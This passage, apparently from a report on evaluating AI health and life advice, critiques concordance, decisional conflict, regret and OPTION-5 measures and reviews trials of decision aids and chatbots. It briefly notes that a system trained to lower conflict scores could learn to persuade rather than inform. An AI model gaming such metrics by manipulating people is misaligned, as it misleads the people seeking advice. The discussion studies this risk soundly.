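predicted chance of surgery = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The decision counts as a match if the chance is over 50% and the patient had surgery, or if it is lower and they didn't. Suppose all three patients give 10 to not being limited, and their other ratings are as follows:

| | Ida | Jens | Karen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Avoid surgery | 2 | 5 | 4 |
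| Avoid long-term pain medicine | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoid a long recovery | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| **Treatment matches stated preference** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Dissonance** | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| **Predicted chance of surgery** | 76% | 61% | 66% |
| **Treatment matches prediction** | Yes | No | Yes |

The simple match and the regression both count two of the three decisions as matches, but they give the same result only for Ida. An evaluator who saw only the totals would think the formulas gave the same result for everyone.

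Each formula based on goals has its own weakness. Dissonance gives every goal equal weight, so it rates Jens as badly served largely because he would like less pain, as nearly everyone with arthritis would. The regression gives goals different weights, but uses the same weights for every patient. A hip patient who gives 10 to not being limited has a predicted chance of surgery of at least 57%, even if they also give 10 to avoiding surgery, so the formula always counts it as a mismatch if they decline the operation. In the 2011 study, 77% of patients gave 10 to not being limited.

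The evidence on how well the formulas agree for real patients is only indirect. In the 2011 study, the average predicted chance of surgery was 74% for patients who said they preferred surgery, 59% for those who were unsure and 40% for those who preferred other treatments. These averages fall in the right order, but they don't show how often the formulas agree about the same person. The formulas clearly differ on unsure patients, whom the simple match always counts as failures.

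Trials have also defined concordance in other ways. Six of the 13 that reported it used a measure of "informed choice". Some versions combine a knowledge score, how clear patients feel about their values, and whether they can name a preferred option. Sepucha and colleagues warned in a 2013 review that such a composite may only duplicate the findings that patients know more and feel less conflicted, without comparing their choices with their goals. *A Scoping Review of Goal Concordance Measures in Geriatrics and Palliative Care* also found no gold standard for measuring concordance in patients who are seriously ill or have several conditions.

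### Decisional conflict and regret

The most common questionnaire in those 86 trials, the Decisional Conflict Scale, asks patients whether they feel informed, clear about their values, supported, certain and satisfied with the decision. O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993) lists 16 statements, such as "I know the benefits of each option" and "This decision is easy for me to make." Patients answer each from "strongly agree" (0) to "strongly disagree" (4), and the scorer multiplies the average by 25 to get a score from 0 to 100.

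According to the manual, patients who score below 25 tend to act on their decision, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure. Someone who answers "agree" to all 16 statements scores exactly 25, so a lower score requires strongly agreeing with at least one.

*Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most studies didn't report at what point in the decision they measured conflict. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because a patient will naturally feel less sure before talking to the surgeon than after booking the operation.

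A more serious problem is that people can feel sure and be wrong. Sepucha and Fowler describe a large American survey about nine common medical decisions that found no relation between how informed patients felt and how many factual questions they got right. In the trial reported in *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026), women offered the aid felt more informed, but their knowledge scores were not detectably higher. However, only 44% of them had looked at the aid, and the researchers measured the feeling before the consultation and the knowledge afterwards.

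O'Connor's manual cites a study in which people were three times as likely to fail a knowledge test for each extra unit of decisional conflict. But a low conflict score is weak evidence that someone is informed, and a knowledge test is a much better way to find out.

The Decision Regret Scale is for use after the choice. It has five statements, including "I regret the choice that was made" and "The decision was a wise one." Under the instructions in PhenX Toolkit, a catalogue of research measures, scorers convert each answer to a number from 0 to 100 and add these up. That would give a maximum of 500, so scorers need to reverse the scores for the statements that express regret and then take the average to get the intended range of 0 to 100.

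PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* reports that answers to the five statements are consistent with one another and that the scale correlates well with measures of satisfaction and conflict. The correlation is reassuring, but all three measures could partly reflect how content someone is in general. The statement "The choice did me a lot of harm" also mixes the decision with its result. A driver with lasting glare could truthfully agree with it even if surgery had been a sensible risk.

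### How the scores can favour bad advice

The regression formula is circular because it is fitted to the treatments patients received and then used to judge those same treatments. Suppose surgeons at one clinic operate on 90% of patients, whatever their goals. A formula fitted to that clinic would predict surgery for nearly everyone, and about 90% of decisions would count as matches. In the 2011 study, 73% of treatments matched the prediction, but predicting surgery for everyone would have matched 62%, because 62% of the patients had surgery.

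The simple match can also be circular because whoever gives the advice can shape the preference. Pedersen and colleagues asked patients for their preference a week after the consultation. By then, a patient may prefer surgery because the surgeon recommended it, in which case the match partly reflects persuasion. In the 2011 study, patients rated their goals about a year after deciding, when many had had the operation and some may have adjusted their goals to fit.

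For the eye surgery question, suppose an evaluator writes a five-question test about risks, costs, glare, reading glasses and contact lenses, and gives it to the driver who would pay $400,000 to avoid lasting glare and is therefore better off with glasses. The driver might respond like this to the two answers from the rubric example, A, which recommended surgery, and B, which left the choice open but didn't mention reading glasses:

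| | After answer A | After answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score | 100% | 80% |
| Preferred option | Surgery | Not sure |
| What the driver does | Has surgery | Keeps the glasses for now |
| Informed and patient-centred decision | Yes | No |
| Decisional conflict | 12.5 | 43.75 |

The conflict scores are based on assumed responses to the 16 statements. After answer A, the driver strongly agrees with eight and agrees with the other eight. After answer B, the driver agrees with eight, is neutral about four and disagrees with four. Answer A does better on every score, even though it led to the worse choice. A system trained to lower decisional conflict or raise the number of matches could therefore learn to persuade people instead of helping them decide.

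Asking for the driver's preference before giving any advice wouldn't solve this, because that preference would be uninformed. In a delegated system, the worker responsible for (e) could instead explain the facts and record the driver's ratings before anyone writes a recommendation. The evaluator could then compare the final choice with those ratings. The recommendation couldn't influence the ratings, though the worker's wording still could.

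### Scoring the conversation

Trained raters score Observer OPTION-5 from a recording of the consultation, not from the patient's answers. They give the clinician 0 to 4 on each of five items, then multiply the total by five to get a score from 0 to 100. Because human raters are expensive, *Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making* (Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the scoring.

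They used transcripts of 287 consultations between 12 surgeons and women with early breast cancer, each of which two people had already scored from the recording. Forty transcripts went into improving the prompt. For example, adding detailed descriptions and examples of each score helped. The other 247 were for testing. The table shows how closely the two human raters' scores correlated with each other, and how closely each model's scores correlated with the average of the two:

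| What the clinician should do | Two people | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that there is a choice | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Offer support in thinking it through | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Explain and compare the options | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Ask about the patient's preferences | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Build those preferences into the decision | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| **Total score** | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

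The models did best on the two items about preferences, which are the most useful for personal decisions. They did much worse than people at judging how well the surgeon explained the options.

Selvaraj and colleagues treat 0.77 as the highest correlation a model could reach, which would put GPT-4o at 83% of the maximum. This seems too generous. The average of two raters is more reliable than either rater alone. If *r* is the correlation between two equally good raters whose errors are independent, the highest possible correlation with their average is:

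√(2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)) = √(1.54 ÷ 1.77) = 0.93

GPT-4o scored 69% of the maximum by that standard, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63%. Newer models have replaced both and may well score higher.

The way the researchers combined scores could also have inflated them. The models read each transcript in pieces of 120 lines. If any piece earned points for an item, the item's final score was the average of the non-zero scores. A surgeon who asked about preferences once, and did it well, could therefore score as high as one who kept returning to them. This may be one reason GPT-4o's scores were about 6 points out of 100 higher than the human raters'.

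The models were better at comparing surgeons than at judging single consultations. When the researchers averaged the scores for each surgeon, the correlation with human scores rose to 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Averaging removes some of the random error, so a model might be good enough to rank two advice systems over hundreds of conversations. However, these correlations are uncertain because there were only 12 surgeons, and all the consultations came from a trial in which some of the surgeons had trained with a decision aid.

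OPTION-5 has no item for whether the clinician's facts are right, and even perfect agreement with human raters would not fix that. A clinician can explain the options clearly, ask what the patient wants and refer to the reply while quoting a complication rate that is ten times too low.

### Using the instruments for other decisions

In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) tested an AI decision aid that predicts each patient's benefits and risks from a knee replacement. They gave patients who used it the conflict and regret scales and part of the knee instrument.

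The main measure of "decision quality" in this trial was very different from the Danish one. It was five questions about the conversation, such as how much the patient and clinicians had discussed reasons not to operate. The researchers left out the knowledge test because it was long and mostly about surgery, and they reported the match between preference and treatment separately. A patient could therefore get full marks for decision quality in this trial and fail in the Danish one. Conflict scores averaged below 4 in both groups, so close to zero that they had little room to improve.

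A delegated-reasoning system could use most of the instruments for eye surgery, but a career change would need more rewriting:

| Instrument | Eye surgery | Career change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and risk questions | Write new questions from trials and price lists | Write new questions for each person; many have no known answer |
| Preferred against actual choice | Add "wait" as an option | Agree on the options and on when to check |
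| Dissonance | Write a new list of goals | Let the person list their own goals |
| Regression | Collect ratings and choices from hundreds of patients | Impractical, because the options differ from person to person |
| Decisional Conflict Scale | Insert the options | Also reword "risks and side effects" |
| Decision Regret Scale | Name the decision | Name the decision |
| Observer OPTION-5 | Score the system instead of the clinician | Also replace the references to health |

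The regret scale needs the least adaptation because its statements don't mention medicine. On its *Decision Regret Scale* page, the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute allows free use of its measures, but the only change it permits is adding the specific condition or decision. An evaluator who wanted to remove "side effects" from the conflict scale would probably need permission, and would have to test the new wording before relying on the old cut-offs.

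The best starting point for measuring concordance outside medicine may be a planning form. *Ottawa Personal Decision Guide for Two* (Stacey, O'Connor and Jacobsen, 2015) has people list the advantages and disadvantages of each option and rate how much each one matters from 0 to 5. Someone thinking of leaving teaching could list "more time with my children", which no standard questionnaire would have included, and give it a 5. An evaluator could then calculate dissonance from the person's own list. The person might still leave out something important, so the system would need to suggest considerations without suggesting how much they should matter.

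## What trials of decision aids and AI advisers found

Researchers have used these instruments in more than 200 randomised trials of decision aids and in a few small trials of AI advisers. These trials also test the instruments. If people who get good help score no better than people who don't, either the help made no difference or the instrument can't detect the difference it made.

### The 2024 Cochrane review

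Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, first reviewed decision aids in 2003. The latest edition of its review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, including those about heart treatments, cancer screening and joint replacement. Each trial compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information, material on another topic or nothing.

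The table gives the average effect of the aids, the 95% confidence interval (the range of averages that fits the data reasonably well) and the reviewers' certainty, where the abstract states it.

| Measure | Effect of an aid | 95% interval | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that matches values | 1.75 times as common | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 | High |
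| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as common | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 lower | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 7.9 lower | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as common | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | High |
| Regret, out of 100 | 1.2 lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 | High |
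| Consultation, aid used beforehand | 3.0 minutes shorter | 7.8 shorter to 1.9 longer | 5 | Not stated |
| Consultation, aid used during it | 1.5 minutes longer | 0.8 to 2.2 longer | 8 | Not stated |

If 30% of patients made an informed choice that matched their values under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 would raise that to about 53%. The 11.9-point gain in knowledge is more modest than it may look, since on a five-question test it equals about six extra right answers for every ten patients.

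The Cochrane reviewers were less certain about values concordance because only a tenth of the trials measured it (*Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*). Their estimate has also fallen from 2.06, which Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) based on ten trials and low-quality evidence in the previous edition. The estimates for knowledge and risk perception also shrank slightly as the number of trials doubled, but all three effects remain clearly positive.

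Much less is known about what happened to patients afterwards. The 2017 edition found no apparent difference in anxiety or health. For the 2024 edition, the reviewers looked for health outcomes tied to what patients had said they wanted, such as less pain in someone who had chosen surgery for that reason. Jordan (2024) reports that no trial had measured such outcomes (*Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*).

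### Why the largest effects are on what aids teach

Decision aids have the most effect on people's knowledge of the facts they present. If a leaflet gives the rate of serious complications as 5 in 100 patients, and people are then tested on that figure, those who read the leaflet have an obvious advantage. They will probably feel better informed too. Getting the right treatment also depends on the patient working out what they want and a clinician providing it.

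Differences between aids fit this explanation. Sepucha and colleagues summarised an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, which found that more detailed aids taught patients more, and that patients understood risks more accurately when they were given in numbers rather than words. Aids that included an explicit exercise for working out patients' values increased the share of informed choices that matched those values.

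The measure of values concordance counts only informed choices, so it can rise just because patients know more. Its ratio of 1.75, though nearly as large as the effect on risk perception, may therefore not be an exception. Suppose 75% of patients get the treatment they prefer, whether or not they are well informed, and an aid raises the share who are well informed from 40% to 70%. The share who are both well informed and get the treatment they prefer then rises from 30% to 52.5%, a ratio of 1.75, even though the aid hasn't helped any more patients get the treatment they prefer.

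This case is invented, and some trials in the review measured the match in other ways. Still, it is a good reason to report knowledge and matching separately as well as together.

### The Danish trial

Pedersen and colleagues found no such benefit in their trial of patients with severe arthritis of the hip or knee, published in April 2026. They randomly assigned 20 surgeons. Ten had three hours of training and then used a booklet with patients during the consultation, while the other ten consulted as usual. The booklet set out the advantages and disadvantages of surgical and non-surgical treatment, with simple statistics and patients' stories.

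Among the 581 patients analysed, 43% in the booklet group and 44% in the usual group made a good (informed and patient-centred) decision. Consultations with the booklet took 3.9 minutes longer.

The researchers call the result inconclusive because nobody has established how large a difference on this score would matter to patients. The risk ratio was 0.9, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.2, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is possible. The interval rules out a benefit as large as the Cochrane average, at least for this booklet in these two hospitals. A benefit that large would have raised the share of good decisions from 44% to 77%, while the top of the interval corresponds to only about 53%. The two results don't contradict each other, since the Cochrane interval describes the average of many trials and individual aids can do much better or worse.

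The trial's 581 patients also provided less information than 581 independent patients would have, because patients who see the same surgeon tend to resemble one another in what they learn and choose. Judging by the width of the published intervals, they provided about as much information as roughly 340 independent patients would have.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the booklet may have made no clear difference partly because Danish patients usually have long treatment from their own doctor and a physiotherapist before they see a surgeon, so many arrive informed and already want an operation. In earlier American comparison groups, only 25% to 32% of decisions were good. Prior treatment can't be the whole explanation, though, because 42% of the Danish patients in each group scored below the knowledge threshold, which left room for improvement.

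They also suspect that patients had too little time to reflect because the patients first saw the booklet during the consultation. The 2017 Cochrane review found similar gains in knowledge whether patients used an aid before or during the visit, which makes this suspicion less convincing.

A more likely reason is that the comparison group learned the same facts. The researchers had told surgeons in both groups to give every patient the standard information about joint replacement that the knowledge test covers. Surgeons in the comparison group also knew about the study and may have explained more than they normally would.

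### Fewer operations, same score

The booklet group differed from the usual group in one respect that the main score missed. Surgeons initially scheduled surgery for 62% of patients in the booklet group and 84% in the usual group. The gap then narrowed as some patients who had first tried other treatment went on to have an operation:

| Share of all patients | Booklet | Usual consultation |
|---|---|---|
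| Preferred surgery, one week after the visit | 65% | 76% |
| Preferred non-surgical treatment | 20% | 10% |
| Preferred non-surgical treatment and received it | 11% | 2% |
| Had surgery within six months | 79% | 88% |
| Well informed | 58% | 58% |
| Received the preferred treatment | 71% | 74% |

The booklet may have caused this difference by making the alternatives to surgery more real to patients. But the surgeons chose which patients to enrol and knew which group each was in, so the groups may have differed from the start. Knee patients in the booklet group rated their health at a median of 65 out of 100, compared with 50 in the other group, and healthier patients have less reason to choose surgery.

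Even if the booklet was responsible, the score for good decisions would hardly change, because a patient who switches from wanting and getting surgery to wanting and getting exercise keeps the same score. This is sensible, since a score that rewarded fewer operations would favour one of the options. But it also means that the score can miss a benefit to a minority. Among patients who preferred to avoid surgery, about half of those in the booklet group avoided it, compared with roughly a fifth in the usual group. These shares come from only about 55 and 30 patients, so they justify further study but don't establish a benefit.

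The timing of the score is also a problem. The researchers asked patients for their preferences after a week but identified their treatment from records at six months. A patient who wanted to try exercise first, found that it didn't help and then asked for surgery would count as a mismatch.

### A predictive model for knee surgery

Jayakumar and colleagues got much better results with an AI-enabled aid for knee replacement. The AI was a predictive model, not a chatbot, and was trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had had the operation. Given one patient who benefited and one who didn't, the model would give the first the higher chance of benefit 77% of the time. The corresponding figure for complications was 72%.

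All 201 patients in the trial read or watched the same educational material. The 101 patients in the AI group also answered questions about their preferences and received a report with their own predictions, which they reviewed with the surgeon. The main results were:

| Measure | Full aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| "Decision quality" (how fully they discussed the choice), out of 100 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
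| Treatment matched preference | 91% | 76% |
| Decisional conflict, out of 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Regret after 3 months, out of 100 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| Regret after 6 to 9 months | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Knee health after 3 months, out of 100 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Knee health after 6 to 9 months | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Had a knee replacement | 25% | 15% |

The 13-point difference in "decision quality" (interval 5 to 20) amounts to about two thirds of a question for the average patient, since each of the five questions is worth 20 points. The aid gave patients and surgeons a report to talk about, so this too is an effect on something the aid directly supplies. The better match between preference and treatment is more impressive because it depends on what happens after the conversation.

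The difference in knee health is too large for the extra operations to explain. The full-aid group had about ten more operations per 100 patients, so each extra operation would have had to add more than 200 points on a 100-point scale. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to stick to their treatment, but they didn't test this. Patients rated their own knees and knew which aid they had received, which may have influenced their answers.

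The difference in knee health, whatever its cause, makes the lower regret hard to interpret. The groups had similar knee health and similar regret at three months, but at six to nine months the full-aid group had much better knee health and less regret. Those patients may have regretted their decisions less because they had decided well or because their knees hurt less.

The trial took place at one clinic that offered an unusually wide range of non-surgical treatment. Both surgeons knew which patients had the full aid, and one had helped develop it, though he reports no personal financial interest. A surgeon who believes in a tool may discuss the options more thoroughly with patients who have it, and that alone would raise the main score.

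### Trials of chatbots

The trials of chatbots are smaller and their results conflict. Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomised 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to three groups. One group asked ChatGPT-4o about their main concern before seeing the specialist, another asked afterwards, and the third didn't use it. Decisional conflict was low in all three groups, with no detectable difference straight away or after three months. Understanding of the diagnosis and satisfaction with the visit were also similar.

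With about 42 patients per group, the trial could have missed a useful effect. If patients' conflict scores typically varied by about 15 points around the average, the trial could reliably detect only differences of 9 points or more between two groups. Low scores leave little room for a drop that large. The chatbot also differed from a decision aid because patients asked it whatever they liked. Reading its answers required the skills of a student in the last years of American high school, which may have made them less useful.

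Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues, in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, report a more favourable preliminary result from 51 patients with hip or knee arthritis. Before seeing the surgeon, one group received information from a generative AI chatbot that took account of their goals. That group later averaged 8.3 on the part of the conflict scale about being clear on one's values, compared with 22.6 for usual care.

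That is a large difference, but the evidence for it is weak. Lum and colleagues report four significant differences, with p-values between 0.029 and 0.044, and no significant change on the rest of the scale. The full scale has 16 statements and five subscores, which allows 21 comparisons. About one of them should fall below 0.05 by chance even if the chatbot has no effect, and chance results tend to cluster because the answers are related. The significant differences will also tend to be overestimates, because only a large difference can reach significance in a trial of 51 patients.

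The largest difference comes from the smallest trial. Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues (2026), in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, tested a GPT-4 chatbot called Alex on cancer patients who were eligible for a genetic test. Alex answered from a library that clinical experts had checked, and patients could order the test through it. The comparison group got a letter that recommended making an appointment. After six months, the results for the 28 patients analysed were:

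| Measure | Alex | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict, out of 100 | 33 | 53 |
| Regret, out of 100 | 17.5 | 37 |
| Knowledge of inherited cancer, out of 10 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Had the genetic test | 11 of 15 | 1 of 13 |

Patients who used Alex were surer of their decision and regretted it less, but they knew no more than the others. Tundealao and colleagues suggest that the test results may explain much of the differences in certainty and regret. Of the 11 people tested with Alex's help, seven got a negative result and four got an uncertain one, and the researchers describe both as generally reassuring. Some people in the letter group may still have been deciding, which by itself would raise their conflict scores.

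Early testers asked for clearer language, so Alex also told patients that testing was "highly recommended". That wording is reasonable for a test that national guidelines recommend, but firm advice may lower conflict by itself.

The two chatbot trials that name their model used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both now several generations old. Larger tests of AI advice have mostly used other measures. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* gave people medical scenarios with known answers. Those who used a language model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The British trial had people discuss personal problems with an AI and measured their later well-being.

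Other recent work is still at an early stage. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* found that rheumatologists considered most of the aid's outputs acceptably safe, but agreement on which treatment to recommend was low. A trial registered as *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* (2023) compares a language-model chatbot with decision aid booklets for cataract patients, which is a harder and more useful test than a comparison with usual care. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* concludes that the evidence so far justifies "cautious interest". One review it cites found 39 publications on AI in planning care with patients, but they varied too much to calculate an average effect.

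### Why the trials disagree

The four trials of AI advisers form a suspiciously neat pattern:

| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Conflict in the comparison group | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayakumar and colleagues | 201 | Education | 3 | 2 lower |
| Wood and colleagues | 125 | Usual care | Low | None detected |
| Lum and colleagues | 51 | Usual care | 23 (values only) | 14 lower (values only) |
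| Tundealao and colleagues | 28 | A letter | 53 | 20 lower |

The effect on conflict is larger in smaller trials and in trials where the comparison group had more conflict, and it is largest against the weakest comparator. Four trials are too few to show which of these factors matters most, but trials of ordinary decision aids suggest that the starting level of conflict and the comparator both matter.

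*An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* cites a randomised trial in which conflict fell from 53 to 31 with an aid and rose slightly, from 49 to 52, with the usual information. In *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*, by contrast, both groups already felt well informed, averaging 18 and 19 on that part of the conflict scale. The paper cites two similar trials in which the comparison group got a good leaflet. Patients who used the aid in those trials learned more or felt better prepared, but they were no less conflicted.

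Trials need a comparison group because conflict tends to fall anyway once people have talked to someone. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients' average conflict fell from 57 to 10 with counselling alone and from 43 to 9 with counselling and an aid. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the aid added nothing for patients, though it seemed to help their carers a little. The German study of the prostate cancer aid only compared its users before and after, so it can't show how much of their improvement came from the aid.

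Lack of blinding affects nearly all this research, because patients know whether they have used a chatbot and surgeons know whether they have opened a booklet. In 161 of the 209 trials in the 2024 Cochrane review, the reports were too vague for the reviewers to judge the resulting risk of bias. The problem matters more for some measures than others, since knowing they got the new tool may lead people to say they feel more confident but won't help them remember that the complication rate is 5 in 100.

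### Which measures moved

Tests of knowledge and risk perception have the best record. Scores on them improved in many trials and are harder to inflate through enthusiasm. Unfortunately, the AI trials made little use of these tests. Jayakumar and colleagues left out the knowledge test, and Alex made no difference to scores on the one Tundealao and colleagues used.

Decisional conflict changes when people start out unsure and have little other help. It can also change without any gain in knowledge, as it did with Alex.

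Regret barely changed in the 22 trials that measured it. It fell in the trials of the knee aid and of Alex, but both times the group with less regret had also received better news about their health. Regret is a poor measure for choosing between advisers because it responds mainly to good news.

Ratings of the clinician and the visit changed least. On the CollaboRATE questionnaire, patients rate how much effort staff made to explain, to listen and to include what mattered to them. Scores showed no clear difference in the Danish trial, where 35% of the booklet group and 32% of the usual group gave top marks, or in the knee trial, where the groups averaged 25.6 and 25.0 out of 27. The knee trial groups also rated their satisfaction at 9.7 and 9.5 out of 10, so even a much better aid could hardly have raised it.

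These results don't directly show which measures can distinguish a good aid from a weak one, because most trials compare an aid with usual care. For the 2017 edition, the Cochrane reviewers removed 28 studies that had compared detailed aids with simple ones. The knee trial offers more direct evidence because both groups received the same education. Its most useful measures for distinguishing the full aid from the partial one were the questions about the conversation and the match between preference and treatment.

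### Testing delegation itself

No trial described here tested a system that splits a question, delegates the parts and combines the replies. The knee aid comes closest to having separate branches. In the surgery tree, its educational material covers the options (a) and general rates (b), its predictive model covers the personal rates (c), and its preference questions cover (e). But its designers fixed those parts in advance for everyone, and the patient and surgeon combined the results themselves. Its success is evidence for giving people personal predictions and asking about their preferences, which a direct answer could also do.

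To test delegation, an evaluator would need to compare a split system with a direct answer from the same model on the same budget. Suppose they randomise people considering laser eye surgery to one of these or to a clinic's leaflet, with these invented results:

| Measure | Leaflet | Direct answer | Split system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rate of lasting glare | 35% | 70% | 72% |
| Informed and got the preferred option | 30% | 52% | 54% |
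| Decisional conflict, out of 100 | 30 | 18 | 17 |

The split system leads to 1.8 times as many good decisions as the leaflet, slightly better than the Cochrane average. Nearly all of that improvement comes from using the model at all, and splitting the question adds two percentage points.

The second comparison also needs far more people. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 54% needs about 60 people per group, while one for the difference between 52% and 54% needs nearly 10,000. Giving each person both systems wouldn't help much, because they would remember what they learned from the first. Stand-in questions don't have this problem, since both systems can answer the same ones. It therefore makes sense to use stand-in questions to test whether splitting improves the facts, and to save trials with real people for larger differences, such as whether either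 system does better than the leaflet.

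## Judging advice by what happens later

Trials with real people can also run long enough to show how their lives go, which is what most people who ask for advice ultimately care about. But one person's result is a poor guide to whether the advice was good, because luck affects it so much. People still tend to judge decisions by their results, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew.

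### Outcome bias

The classic evidence comes from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In one of its cases, a 55-year-old man had to stop work because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

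Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind a doctor's decision to operate, and behind similar decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the doctor an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The operation was a good bet in both cases, because it gave the patient a 92% chance of living about fifteen more years. That averages 13.8 years, compared with the ten he could expect without the operation.

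A good result raised the rating by 0.70 points across seven matched pairs of cases. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, but those seven also gave higher ratings when the result was good.

Even the result of the option not taken affected how people rated a decision. In another experiment, a man took a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

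One experiment tested how outcomes affect trust. Participants imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for every red card. The student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. In one version both cards were red, and in the other both were black. Switching was a mistake after a red card, which suggested that the unknown deck had many of them, but it made sense after a black one. The losing student had therefore decided better than the winning student. But of the 29 participants who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 less.

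In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people judged the heart operation online. Each saw only one result, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating, as some of the students had. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, a much larger gap than in the original study. Only 44 people said results shouldn't count, and their average rating was also higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96).

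Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can suggest a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that results help people estimate the odds for similar decisions later. The first point matters less with an AI adviser, because the evaluator usually has the whole conversation. Evaluators should grade that conversation without knowing how things turned out. The person who took the advice does know, so their later opinion of it will probably depend partly on luck.

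### A good choice that goes wrong

The two lorry drivers with a 1% risk of lasting glare show how little one result can say. Using the same amounts as before ($3,000 to be rid of glasses and $1,000 in extra cost), surgery is worth this much to each of them:

| | Would pay $50,000 to avoid glare | Would pay $400,000 to avoid glare |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting glare (99%) | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| Lasting glare (1%) | −$48,000 | −$398,000 |
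| Average | +$1,500 | −$2,000 |

Surgery is right for the bolder driver and wrong for the more cautious one, but it will go well for 99 out of 100 drivers of either kind. An evaluator who counted cases of glare would give the same score for recommending surgery to either driver, even though it is good advice only for the bolder one. That advice is still right if the bolder driver turns out to be the one in 100 who gets glare.

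One result is also weak evidence of whether a system judged the risk properly. Suppose a careful system recommends surgery only to people with a 1% risk of glare, while a careless one recommends it to people with a 3% risk. A good result is only 1.02 times as likely with the careful system. A case of glare is better evidence because it is three times as likely with the careless system, but most evaluators following a single driver will never see one.

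### Averaging over many people

Luck matters less in a large group. If *Y*₁ is how well a person does with the advice and *Y*₀ is how well they do without it, nobody can calculate *Y*₁ − *Y*₀ for a single person, because only one of the two happens. But if people are randomly assigned to get the advice or not, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including luck. The difference between their average results then estimates the average of *Y*₁ − *Y*₀.

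The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect compared with the ordinary variation between people. If *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the results, a trial needs roughly this many people per group:

*n* ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

The 16 comes from two conventions, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Together they require the true difference between groups, *d*, to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error is √(2 ÷ *n*) with *n* people per group, so *n* must be 15.7 ÷ *d*², which rounds to 16 ÷ *d*². Detecting an effect of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, takes 400 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400.

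Advice will often have effects nearer to 0.05 standard deviations, because it mostly works by changing what people do, and many people would have done the same thing anyway. If advice changes the decision of one person in ten, and each of those people gains half a standard deviation, the average effect is 0.05.

The problem is worse when comparing two AI systems, because they will usually recommend the same thing. An evaluator could get around this by privately putting each person's question to both systems, enrolling only the people for whom they disagree, and choosing at random which recommendation to show. If the better recommendation improves outcomes by half a standard deviation and everyone follows what they see, 64 people per group would be enough. If only half do, and the rest act as they would have anyway, the trial needs 256 per group. The evaluator would have to screen many more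 people, but would only have to follow up those enrolled.

Asking people how they are doing before they get the advice also reduces the number of people needed. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the earlier score multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, the study needs about 2,300 people per group instead of 6,400.

### The UK advice trial

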